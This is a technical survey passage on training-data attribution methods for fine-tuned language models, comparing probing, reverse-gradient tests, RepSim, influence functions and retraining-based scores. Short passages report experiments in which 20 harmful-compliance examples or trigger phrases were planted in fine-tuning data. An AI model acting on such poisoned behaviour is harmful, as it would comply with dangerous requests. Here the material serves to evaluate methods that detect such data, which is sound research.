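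The case for treating this as attribution rests on a resemblance between attention and training. Attention compares the current token with each earlier token's key and adds up the corresponding values, weighted by the match. In a simplified version without the softmax, the values $v_i$ and keys $k_i$ of a training example in the prompt contribute

$$\Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)q$$

to the output for the current token's query vector $q$. This has the same effect as adding the matrix in brackets to a weight matrix. The same matrix results from one gradient step, starting from zero, on the task of predicting each value from its key. Jiao and colleagues therefore hypothesise that reading an example and taking a training step on it change the answer's likelihood in similar ways. If so, the probing score should also agree with the gradient inner product, which approximates the effect of one step.

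The hypothesis goes well beyond what the algebra shows. Real transformers use softmax and have other layers between the attention layers, and the argument's gradient step reduces a different loss from the one used in fine-tuning. Chlon and Huang derive an exact version for softmax attention, in which the prompt still acts like a weight update. But its step sizes change with each query, whereas fine-tuning makes one update for all queries.

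To test the hypothesis, Jiao and colleagues computed the probing score, the effect of one real training step, and the gradient inner product on two models. The held-out examples came from Alpaca, and the training examples came from Alpaca or other kinds of data. The table gives the rank correlations for Pythia-1B first, then for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Training data | Probing and gradient product | Probing and one real step | One real step and gradient product |
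|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instructions | 0.73, 0.54 | 0.61, 0.36 | 0.78, 0.57 |
| Questions | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.13 | 0.78, 0.87 |
| Questions about a document | 0.21, 0.13 | 0.17, 0.26 | 0.86, 0.88 |
| Pretraining text | 0.07, 0.12 | 0.03, 0.05 | 0.65, 0.63 |

Probing agrees fairly well with gradients when the training and held-out examples belong to the same kind of task, and hardly at all otherwise. The gradient product approximates the effect of one training step well in both cases, so the disagreement arises because reading an example has a different effect from training on it. Within Alpaca, agreement was better when the texts were more similar, but similarity did not help across different tasks.

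Jiao and colleagues found a similar result in a small transformer trained to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. Two examples share a task if the same coefficients generated them. Agreement was high for examples from the same task with reasonably similar inputs, but it broke down as the number of examples in the prompt increased, up to 40. Probing is therefore a poor way to estimate the combined effect of many examples.

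Both scores were also only moderately good at choosing training data. Jiao and colleagues grouped the Alpaca examples by probing score, made matching groups from the gradient ranking, and fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 700 examples from each group. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each fine-tuned model's answers with the base model's. The model trained on the best probing group won 62.3 per cent of comparisons, and the one trained on the best gradient group won 64.0 per cent. For the groups with scores up to 0.5, the figures were 56.7 and 54.5 per cent. But the model trained on the examples that probing ranked highest, with scores above 0.9, won only 51.8 per cent. Each of these examples helps with more than nine questions in ten, which makes them much like the hubs in hidden-state similarity, and a training set made up of them may be too uniform.

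In the Vienna case, format would also distort the scores. Almost any of the 5,000 pairs, when placed in the prompt, would show the base model that it should answer briefly. Chlon and Huang's method for valuing parts of a prompt corrects for this by comparing each part with a control that has the same form but irrelevant content. If a pair about a painter raises the probability of "Danube" from 0.1 to 0.25, then 0.92 of the Budapest pair's 1.25 nats come from form and 0.34 from content. Copying can also distort the scores, because a model can repeat "Danube" from an answer in the prompt even if training on that answer would have had little effect on this question.

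Scoring all 52,000 Alpaca examples with Pythia-1B took 10 hours of GPU time with probing and 90 with gradient products. Probing doesn't require access to the weights, so it also works on a hosted model that reports the probability of a given answer. However, it requires a separate pass through the model for every combination of training example and held-out question. For 5,000 training examples and 100 questions, probing takes 500,000 passes, while RepSim takes 5,100.

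### The reverse test and its symmetry

In the reverse test, the researcher trains on the Vienna question and checks each pair, rather than training on each pair and checking the Vienna question. This requires one short update instead of 5,000.

This works because the effect of a small step is symmetric, as the one-step derivation showed. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to whole training runs in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*. They propose that the effect of removing a training example on a test example's loss correlates with the effect of adding the test example to the training set on the training example's loss. Influence functions have this symmetry because the Hessian is a symmetric matrix.

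Symmetry in the approximations doesn't prove symmetry in real training, so Ko and colleagues also retrained image classifiers. For logistic regression, the effects of single examples in the two directions had correlations of 0.97 to 1.00 on three data sets, although rank correlations were lower, at 0.73 to 0.90. For a small neural network, random variation between runs would have hidden the effect of single examples, so they used 30 groups of training examples with between 0 and 100 per cent wrong labels. The correlations were 0.86 to 0.98, though Ko and colleagues have no theory for changes this large. Groups that differ this much in quality are also easy to rank, so the result is weaker evidence that the method can tell apart thousands of clean pairs.

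The optimiser can break the symmetry even for a single step. In the earlier example, the training gradient is (1, 0.01) and the held-out gradient is (0.1, −1). AdamW's first step on the training example raises the held-out loss, which makes the example look harmful. In the reverse direction, AdamW rescales the held-out gradient to (1, −1), whose inner product with the training gradient is 0.99, so the training loss falls and the example looks helpful.

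*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) turns the reverse test into a method called DABGO, which updates the model in both directions.

1. Take a trained model and a text it has generated.
2. Starting from the trained model, take ten gradient steps that make the text more likely.
3. Starting from the same model again, take ten steps that make it less likely.
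4. Compute the mean loss per token of every training example under both new models.
5. Rank the training examples by the absolute difference between the two losses.

The steps divide each parameter's gradient by an estimate of how strongly the training data depend on that parameter. This protects the rest of what the model has learned, and because the scaling is the same for every example, it keeps the one-step symmetry. To first order, the score is proportional to

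$$\left|\,g_u^\top F^{-1} g_o\,\right|,$$

where $F$ is the diagonal matrix of these estimates. That is the influence function with a simpler matrix in place of the Hessian.

Using both directions reduces numerical error, because the second-order errors cancel in the difference if the two updates move the parameters by equal amounts in opposite directions. In practice, most of the benefit comes from the downward steps, because gradients are small and soon shrink further when a likely text is made more likely, but grow when it is made less likely. In one comparison by Berdoz and colleagues, one training step on the top three examples changed the text's likelihood by 22.5% when the examples were chosen with upward steps alone, 83.4% with downward steps alone, and 101.2% with both. Ko and colleagues, however, found that the two directions worked about equally well in their experiments.

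Taking the absolute value is a poor choice for tracing a gain because it can rank a harmful example first. With a single step in each direction and no rescaling, training example A from the one-step derivation, which helped, would have a difference of about 0.10 nats. B, which did harm, would have −0.12, and C about 0.005, so B would have the largest absolute value. Keeping the sign solves this, because an example that helps becomes easier to predict when the answer becomes more likely, and harder to predict when the answer becomes less likely.

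Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on two small GPT-2-style models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and one on books. After a step on the ten top-ranked Wikipedia passages, the likelihood of the generated text changed by 78 per cent on average, compared with 57 per cent for passages chosen by BM25 and 9 per cent for random ones. With one passage, BM25 did better, at 159 per cent against 134. These results mainly confirm the symmetry, since both the method and the test measure the effect of small steps on the finished model. In a stronger check, they removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages and retrained the books model from scratch. The loss on the generated texts rose more than when they removed passages chosen by BM25 or the other methods, but they tested only four texts. Neither experiment concerns fine-tuning, because both models were trained from scratch.

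Some evidence comes from fine-tuned models. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model, on statements of fact and searched for the training examples that expressed the same fact as a test question. With a fixed time limit, the reverse test had a precision of 0.165, compared with 0.137 for TracIn. Part of this difference is because the reverse test was about four times as fast.

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* tests whether the reverse method confuses format with content. A 3-billion-parameter T5 model was trained on four small tasks together, and the test questions asked which number comes after another, with the answer in digits. The reverse method made the correct answers less likely, then measured the loss on each of the four training sets. The table compares the method's scores with the results of retraining without each set. Each column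 is standardised, with a mean of about zero.

| Training set | Retraining | Reverse test | Gradient product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next number, in digits | 1.26 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Next number, in words | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| Length of a word, in digits | −1.06 | −1.10 | −1.68 |
| Length of a word, in words | −0.89 | −0.89 | 0.25 |

The reverse test correctly separated related tasks from unrelated ones, and a shared format did not distort its results. But it did not detect the extra benefit of having both the right task and the right format, which retraining shows clearly. The test is also much easier on whole data sets than on individual pairs.

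The method is sensitive to its settings. In a separate test on a model with 125 million parameters, the reverse scores had a correlation of 0.38 with retraining when the updates used Adam, but −0.10 with plain gradient descent. This fits poorly with the symmetry argument, which holds best for plain steps, though those steps may have been too small to have much effect at the learning rate used. Scores were poor with one test example per batch and better with 256. They improved over the first few passes, then got worse as the model moved too far from its starting point. Ko and colleagues suggest choosing the settings by running the test on a training example and checking that the example itself ranks first.

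After each update, the reverse test requires computing a new loss for every training example, but no gradients for individual training examples. The next table gives the number of forward passes for the 5,000 pairs.

| Method | One held-out question | 100 held-out questions | Other computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 5,000 | 5,000 | None |
| RepSim | 5,001 | 5,100 | None |
| In-context probing | 5,001 | 500,100 | None |
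| DABGO | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 updates per question; scaling estimates from the training data, once |

Running all four is practical for a single question. For many questions, the developer could use hidden-state similarity to pick a few hundred candidates and run the reverse test only on those, but this could miss useful examples that don't resemble the question.

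## Tests in which the right training examples are known

A developer who ranks the 5,000 pairs by hidden states, by gradients and by the reverse test will probably get three different lists for the Vienna question. One way to find out which list to trust is to test the methods on a case where the right training examples are known. Researchers decide beforehand which examples should rank first, for instance because they planted them in the data or because only those examples state the relevant fact. They then rank the training set with each method and count how often the right examples rank first.

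These tests need only one fine-tuned model, so they take far less compute than retraining. But the results depend on which training examples count as the right ones. RepSim has scored nearly 100 per cent on some tests and zero on others.

### The identical class test

An early version, from image classification, is the identical class test, which Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues proposed in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) as a minimum requirement for any similarity measure. The training example that the method ranks first should belong to the same class as the test input. With $C$ equally common classes, a method that picks at random passes $1/C$ of the time, or 10 per cent for ten classes (*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA*, 2024).

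A method can easily pass the test without measuring influence. If it returned any training example with the label the model predicted, it would score 100 per cent whenever the predictions were right. Hanawa and colleagues therefore added the identical subclass test, which merges classes before training. For example, the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, become "animal" and "vehicle". The top-ranked example for a picture of a cat should still be a cat, although the model never saw that label. A frog fails the test, because a frog being an animal does little to explain why the model classified a cat as an animal. A method that returned any example with the predicted label would find a cat about one time in six.

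*DualXDA* uses a version of the test that merges classes at random. A network that has to put frogs and lorries in one class can't rely on features that all animals share, so it presumably learns to recognise each subclass separately.

Both tests assume that the most useful training example comes from the same class, but the one-step formula doesn't guarantee this. Example C in the earlier table had the right answer and a very similar hidden state, yet training on it had almost no effect.

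*An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) tested whether simple similarity could replace influence functions for language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. With BERT models, similarity did about as well as influence functions, although their scores were only modestly correlated. Two methods can therefore do equally well on a test while ranking most of the training data differently.

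### RepSim against influence functions

Li and colleagues report the best results for RepSim in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b with LoRA and compared RepSim with three gradient methods: the plain gradient product and two approximations of the influence function, LiSSA and DataInf. The table gives the share of test inputs for which the top-ranked training example was one of the right ones. The ranges cover both models and, in the last column, all three gradient methods.

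| Right examples | Chance | RepSim | Gradient methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with compliant answers, 8% of the data | 8% | 96–98% | 0.1–21% |
| Sentences with the same emotion, out of five | 20% | 89–92% | 27–44% |
| The same transformation of a sentence, out of ten | 10% | 100% | 14–54% |
| The same type of arithmetic problem, out of ten | 10% | 94–99% for gradients, 100% for RepSim | see left |
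| The same trigger phrase, out of five | at most 20% | 96–100% | 16–43% |

On the arithmetic problems, then, the gradient methods did nearly as well as RepSim, but on the other tasks they were far behind.

In the harmful-data test, Li and colleagues mixed 20 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer, into ordinary instructions. The fine-tuned models then complied with about 90 per cent of other harmful requests, up from almost none. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions alone had no such effect, so the 20 examples as a group caused the change. The lowest gradient score, 0.1 per cent, is well below chance, which means the method consistently ranked an ordinary instruction first.

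RepSim was much worse at finding all the harmful examples. Li and colleagues measured coverage, the share of the 20 harmful examples that appeared among the top 20. When harmful examples made up 8 per cent of the data, RepSim's coverage was 51 per cent for Llama and 16 per cent for Mistral. For Mistral, the top-ranked example was nearly always harmful, but only about three of the top 20 were, compared with 1.6 for a random ranking. Deleting those 20 to clean the data would have left most of the harmful examples in place.

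Shared wording may explain some of RepSim's success. The arithmetic problems come from ten fixed templates that vary only in names and numbers. In the trigger test, the answers to several trigger phrases each have their own opening words, such as "Okey!" or "Sure daddy!" Li and colleagues didn't include a word-matching baseline, so it is unclear how many of these examples BM25 would have found. The emotion task is probably the best test of whether RepSim detects more than shared wording, because people describe the same emotion in many different words.

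Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failure of influence functions. One is that damping cancels out the curvature correction. They argue that the Hessian of a LoRA model has low rank, so that

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1} \approx \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I,$$

which reduces the influence function to a plain gradient product. LiSSA's scores were indeed almost the same as those of the gradient product in most tests. But the approximation holds only where the curvature is small compared with $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, a flat direction gets a weight of 10 and a direction with curvature 10 gets a weight of 0.099. The gradients of training examples tend to lie in the steep directions, so low rank alone doesn't make the correction irrelevant.

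Their next reason is that the theory requires fine-tuning to have converged, and nobody can tell when it has. RepSim's accuracy stayed high throughout training, while the gradient methods' accuracy was unstable.

Finally, they argue that changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmful data and on ordinary data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply. This objection is weaker than it seems, because an influence function multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the test loss, so it can predict very different effects for two changes of the same size in different directions.

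### Tracing invented facts

RepSim did very badly on the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduces. The benchmark uses Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned with LoRA on invented facts, so the model can only have learned each fact from the documents that state it.

In one task, each fact pairs an invented function with the one invented value it always returns. The function and value names are new tokens. Another language model wrote the documents in seven genres, including tutorials, test suites and cheat sheets. The test question has the form "The output of f(67) is", which appears in none of the documents. In the other task, a rule assigns everyday objects to one of two queues. For example, a suitcase goes to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar if it doesn't, whatever its other properties. The test question describes a kind of luggage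 and a combination of properties that the documents never mention.

A harder version of the function task adds one distractor per document. Each distractor is a single line in the exact format of the test question, with the same value but a different function.

The main experiments use 50 facts and vary the number of documents per fact up to 50. The score is recall, which for a fact with ten documents is the share of those ten ranked in the top ten. A random ranking would score 0.01 or 0.02. The table gives recall averaged over the different numbers of documents per fact. EK-FAC is an influence function with a fairly detailed approximation of the curvature. TRAK compresses gradients by random projection and corrects for overlap between training examples.

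| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| RepSim | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| TRAK | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Gradient product | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| EK-FAC with both corrections | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Gradient product with both corrections | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 |

BM25 does well because each function has a unique name and each rule has its own property words, so a word search easily finds the right documents. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether a method misses obvious links, but it can't show that a method finds links a word search would miss.

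EK-FAC outperformed the gradient product on the function task, which is also evidence against the idea that curvature hardly matters for LoRA models. EK-FAC used almost no damping on this task.

RepSim almost always ranked a question's distractors above the documents that stated the fact. The benchmark counts this as an error, but the distractors do train the model to produce the right value after the wording of the question, so some of them may have raised the answer's likelihood. They didn't improve accuracy, though. With at least five documents per fact, accuracy was 100 per cent without distractors and between 78 and 99 per cent with them.

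Repetition also hurt the gradient methods. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, recall on the function task fell from 0.88 to 0.07 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Part of TRAK's fall came from compression, since its recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51 with about 127,000 projected dimensions instead of 4,000. The training schedule may also have contributed. Every model trained for about 1,000 steps, so it saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were 50.

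TRAK's correction for overlap may be another cause. If 50 documents teach the same thing, the correction gives each about a fiftieth of the credit. That is reasonable for estimating the effect of deleting one document, but it makes the documents harder to pick out from thousands of others.

### The log-odds and top-token corrections

*Elucidating* traces much of the gradient methods' trouble to the way they weight tokens. The log-odds correction replaces the usual loss, $-\log p$, with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. As functions of $p$, they have slopes of $-\frac{1}{p}$ and $-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, so their gradients point in the same direction and differ only in size:

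$$\nabla\left(-\log p\right) = (1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The usual loss therefore gives almost no weight to tokens that the model predicts confidently. Suppose that, by the end of training, the model assigns a probability of 0.999 to a function's value and 0.02 to an arbitrary input number in the same document. The factor $1-p$ is 0.001 for the value and 0.98 for the number, so the number has nearly a thousand times the weight, although it contains no information about the fact. Using the log-odds removes this factor.

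The other correction averages the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. A typical document from the function task has about 240 tokens, and averaging them all would dilute the scores of the few that state the value.

The two corrections together raised recall for six gradient methods by 35 to 72 percentage points, averaged over the three tasks. One document about a routing rule moved from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12. Its highest-scoring tokens were mostly item names before the corrections and mostly queue names afterwards.

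Document length caused some of the errors with distractors. A distractor has only about 12 tokens, so averaging over tokens dilutes its score much less than a long document's. With the log-odds, summing the token scores instead of averaging them raised recall from 0.05 to 0.85 for the gradient product and from 0.18 to 0.99 for EK-FAC. TrackStar, which rescales every document's gradient to the same norm, reached a recall of only 0.13 even with both corrections.

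The routing rules remained difficult, perhaps because their evidence is spread over more tokens. The best number of tokens to keep was larger for that task, but a developer working with real data has no known answers to help choose that number. RepSim doesn't score individual tokens, so neither correction applies to it.

The log-odds correction also helped on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark of real facts. The test was to delete the 11,522 top-ranked training examples for 50 facts, retrain a small mT5 model, and measure the drop in accuracy on those facts. The correction increased this drop from 8 to 40 percentage points for TRAK and from 30 to 44 for EK-FAC.

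The same experiment casts doubt on the benchmark's known answers. Deleting every example that the benchmark labels as stating one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Deleting TRAK's corrected selection, which contained 24 per cent of those examples, lowered it much more. That deletion also lowered accuracy by about 12 points on other facts with the same relation, such as other people's birthplaces, which suggests that some of the deleted examples had taught the model what kind of answer to give. A method that found all the labelled examples would have scored perfectly on this benchmark while missing most of what the model depended on.

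### Same category or same fact

RepSim's results in these two sets of tests conflict less than they seem to, because the tests define a correct example differently. In Li and colleagues' tests, any example from the right category counts, while in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, only documents that state the right fact count. In the Vienna case, any of a few hundred questions about rivers would be correct by category, but only a text that links Vienna to the Danube would be correct by fact. Hidden states that distinguish river questions from cookery questions may not distinguish one river from another.

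The tests also differ in whether format is a useful clue. Li and colleagues took their test inputs from the same sources as the training examples, so a match in format usually pointed to the right category. In the function task, the question's format appears in every distractor but in none of the right documents. This can easily mislead RepSim in particular, because it compares only the last token of each text. A test question stops just before its answer, while a tutorial or cheat sheet can end with almost anything.

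The two studies differ in both category and format, so their results can't show how much each contributes. RepSim's failure with distractors suggests that format contributes, but its recall was only 0.10 even without distractors.

### Look-alike examples

DATE-LM, the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, tests the same methods on three practical tasks, and RepSim's results are mixed. Jiao and colleagues designed the fact-tracing task so that word matching would fail. In the training texts that support a fact, they replaced names with related but wrong ones, such as "Google" for "Microsoft". The replacements were meant to teach the model a consistent false fact and to leave the texts with fewer words in common with the test input. The table gives the share of supporting texts that each method placed in its top 50.

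| Model | BM25 | RepSim | Gradient cosine | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

RepSim clearly beats BM25 on the two Llama models and matches the best gradient method on the largest one. So it can trace facts in some settings, even though it failed on invented functions. BM25 doesn't keep its lead from the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, because that lead came from names that the question and the documents shared.

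In the filtering task, each method must find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Jiao and colleagues then made the task harder by adding safe examples that resemble the unsafe ones, such as harmful requests followed by refusals. Each score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. WildGuard is a language model trained to detect harmful content.

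| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim, Pythia-1B | 0.672 | 0.498 |
| RepSim, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| RepSim, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

On the largest model, RepSim was almost perfect until the look-alikes were added. Much of its success must have come from recognising harmful requests, whatever the answer. This is a problem for attribution because training on a refusal should make compliance less likely, yet RepSim still gives the refusal a high score. Example B in the one-step derivation likewise had a similar hidden state but did harm. LESS and the gradient cosine had the same problem, even though they use information about the answer. WildGuard's score barely changed, but it is a classifier that only detects harmful text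 and can't show whether that text affected the model.

In the remaining task, each method chose data for fine-tuning Llama 3 8B with LoRA, and the fine-tuned model was scored on benchmarks. With RepSim's selections, the model scored 61.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with an average of 60.2 for random selections. It scored 59.2 against 59.6 on GSM8K, and 65.9 against 65.6 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. The three random selections ranged from 59.4 to 60.9 on MMLU, so these differences are too small to show that RepSim helped. The gradient cosine was slightly worse than random on all three benchmarks and took nearly twice as much computation as RepSim.

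### Features that accompany the right answer

A training example can also score highly because of something that tends to occur alongside the property under study. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Under the Influence*. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch and tested only gradient methods and BM25, so their figures don't apply directly to fine-tuning or RepSim, but their design addresses a weakness of many known-answer tests.

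1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact that links two names, and find all the training sentences that contain it.
2. Train one model on the full data and another without those sentences.
3. Keep only the test cases that the full model gets right and the other model gets wrong.
4. Check how many of the top-ranked training sentences contain the property.

The third step gives some assurance that the chosen sentences taught the model what the test measures, but it removed most of the facts. For the model trained on Wikipedia, only 261 facts passed, and leaving out the relevant sentences lowered accuracy from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent.

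For those facts, Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten sentences that an influence function ranked highest. Only 19 per cent contained both names, such as Paris and France, while 66 per cent contained just one. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22 per cent, a group that overlaps with the other two. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the preference for fragments to rescaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

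A sentence with only one name may still contribute to the gain. If "Paris" appears often in the training data, the model may become more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about a city, which raises the likelihood of the right answer to the question about France. In the Vienna case, a pair about the length of the Danube could contribute in the same way without linking the river to Vienna. The known-answer test counts such a pair as wrong, even if removing it would reduce the gain.

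Similar cases occurred with grammar. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model prefer "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", because the first two sentences both link "boy" to a masculine pronoun. Most of the highly ranked sentences that lacked the target construction had a grammatical connection of this kind to it.

To reduce the effect of accompanying features, Sindlinger and colleagues score each training sentence on a correct test sentence and subtract its score on a nearly identical incorrect one. For the Vienna question, a developer could subtract the score for the answer "Rhine" from the score for "Danube". Anything that helps both answers equally, such as brevity or naming a river, cancels out. The subtraction was essential for two of the four grammatical constructions but made little difference for the other two or for facts. It also removes the contribution of the answer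 format, which is a real part of the gain.

### Whether the methods agree

Checking whether two methods give the same ranking doesn't require knowing the right training examples. Schoenegger and Roth make this comparison on 1,000 random training documents for each model and task. They measure whether two methods produce the same overall pattern of similarity among the documents, how strongly their rankings for a given test input correlate, and whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents the other ranks higher.

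Random guessing would score 50 per cent on this last measure. Accuracy consistently exceeded 75 per cent only between methods of the same family, such as two gradient methods. Between families, only word matching and external embedding models predicted each other with more than 65 per cent accuracy. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods from different families are not reliable substitutes for one another.

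They also suggest that agreement on pairs could explain why methods with poorly correlated rankings often do equally well in practice. But the two measures are closely related. The predictor uses only the difference between two scores and can learn to reverse its sign, so its accuracy is roughly the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order, or the share they put in opposite orders if that is larger. An accuracy of 75 per cent can therefore mean a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of either 0.5 or −0.5. High accuracy with almost no average correlation may mean that two methods tend to order pairs the same way on some test inputs and the opposite way on others, which would make one a poor substitute for the other.

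Schoenegger and Roth also read the nearest neighbours for 60 comparisons. BM25 often matched documents because they shared a standard instruction or a template assigning the model a persona. RepSim, gradients and an embedding model tended to group documents by the kind of response. They sometimes placed refusals of unsafe requests next to unrelated answers about a model's knowledge cutoff.

Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, reach a more positive conclusion. They compared BM25 with EK-FAC on six pretrained models, using 100 prompts with the models' own responses and a sample of 100,000 training documents. For OLMo2-1B, the two methods shared 11 per cent of their top 100 documents, where unrelated rankings would share 0.1 per cent. A gradient product without the Hessian had only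 1 per cent agreement with BM25. A plausible reason is that the inverse Hessian gives less weight to directions that many documents share, much as BM25 gives less weight to common words.

EK-FAC's top 1,000 documents included 34 per cent of BM25's top 100, but BM25's top 1,000 included only 28 per cent of EK-FAC's top 100.

The two studies differ mainly in which part of the ranking they measure. Anders and colleagues compare the overlap at the very top with chance, so sharing 11 documents out of 100 counts as significant agreement. Schoenegger and Roth's correlations give weight to the whole ranking. If two methods agreed perfectly on the top 100 of 100,000 documents and ranked the rest independently, their rank correlation would be only about 0.003. A random sample of 1,000 documents would contain, on average, one of those 100.

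Another difference is that pretraining documents cover a wide range of subjects, while fine-tuning examples often share a format and a purpose. A shared topic can therefore put the same few pretraining documents at the top of both lists, but there is more room for methods to rank fine-tuning examples differently. Anders and colleagues also measured similarity only by shared words, so their result doesn't show that hidden-state similarity agrees with influence.

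Anders and colleagues propose using BM25 to find candidates and an influence function to rank them more carefully. But their own figures show that a list of 1,000 BM25 candidates would leave out 72 per cent of the documents in EK-FAC's top 100, so the influence function would never score them.

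## Tests by retraining, and representations learned from them

A test with known answers shows whether a method finds the examples that a researcher expects to matter. To check whether those examples did matter, the researcher has to change the training data, fine-tune the base model again, and see how the gain changes. Researchers can also use the results of many such runs to train a small network to predict which examples will help.

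### Ways of changing the training data

The simplest experiment is to retrain without one example. This measures the counterfactual effect directly, but most single effects are too small to detect. Suppose the gain on the Vienna question varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. If removing a pair lowers the gain by 0.47 nats, the developer can detect the effect in a few runs. But if removing it lowers the gain by only 0.01 nats, the developer needs about 800 runs with the pair and 800 without it before the difference is twice its standard error.

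Removing a group of a method's top-ranked examples has a larger effect. One such test is the earlier plan to compare removing the 50 pairs nearest to the Vienna question with removing 50 random pairs.

The developer can also train only on the selected group to test whether those examples are enough to produce the gain. They can be enough without being necessary. For instance, 500 questions about rivers might produce the whole gain on the Vienna question, and so might 500 questions about capitals.

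These group experiments test only the top of a ranking. To test the whole ranking, the developer draws perhaps 100 random subsets of the training data, fine-tunes the base model on each, and checks whether the method's scores predict which subsets produce larger gains. The same 100 models can be reused for every held-out question and every attribution method, so researchers often use this test to compare methods.

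### The linear datamodeling score

The usual measure for random subsets is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *dattri* (2024), a software library for attribution, defines as a rank correlation. If a method gives training example $i$ a score $s_i$ for question $q$, its prediction for a subset is normally the sum of the scores in it. For subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$,

$$\text{LDS}(q)=\rho\Big(\big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}s_i\big\}_{j=1}^m,\ \big\{\text{gain}_j(q)\big\}_{j=1}^m\Big),$$

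where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation and $\text{gain}_j(q)$ is the gain after fine-tuning on $S_j$. The LDS is 1 if the predicted and actual gains put the subsets in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Researchers average it over many questions.

Suppose a method scores six training pairs for the Vienna question. Two are differently worded versions of the Budapest pair and score 0.5 each. The others are about the capital of Austria (0.3), the length of the Danube (0.2), a painter (0.1) and a recipe (−0.1). The developer fine-tunes on five subsets of three pairs each.

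| Subset | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest 1, Budapest 2, painter | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1 | 3 |
| Budapest 1, capital, length | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Budapest 2, length, recipe | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3 | 2 |
| Budapest 1, painter, recipe | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Capital, painter, recipe | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5 | 5 |

The differences in rank are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 6. With no ties, Spearman's formula gives

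$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 6}{5\,(5^2-1)} = 0.7 .$$

The method scores lower because it counts the Budapest pair twice, although the second version adds very little. Its score would be the same if all its predictions were ten times too large, because the score depends only on their order.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) defines the LDS using the examples removed instead of those kept. For subsets of equal size, this produces the same order, because the scores of the kept and removed examples add up to the same total. But removing 1 per cent of the data is a very different test from keeping 1 per cent, so LDS figures from different studies are often not comparable.

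### Random variation between runs

Even a perfect attribution method would usually have an LDS below 1, because two training runs on the same data produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts. The first is the squared distance between the prediction and the average result over many runs, which a better method can reduce. The second is the variance of single runs around that average, which doesn't come from the choice of data, so no method can reduce it.

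Suppose half the variance in gain between subsets comes from the data and half from chance. A perfect prediction of the average gain would then correlate with the results of single runs at √0.5, or 0.71. Averaging five runs per subset would raise this to 0.91. *TRAK* (2023) gives the same explanation for its lower scores on image classifiers when it used one model per subset instead of five.

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the variation by fixing the data order and the initial parameters, so that the same data always produce the same model. Their method, MAGIC, differentiates the held-out loss backwards through the entire training run with respect to a weight on each training example. This gives the effect of a slight change in each weight, and the sum of these effects over a group of examples predicts how the loss changes when the group is removed. When they removed a random 1 per cent of the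 instruction data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

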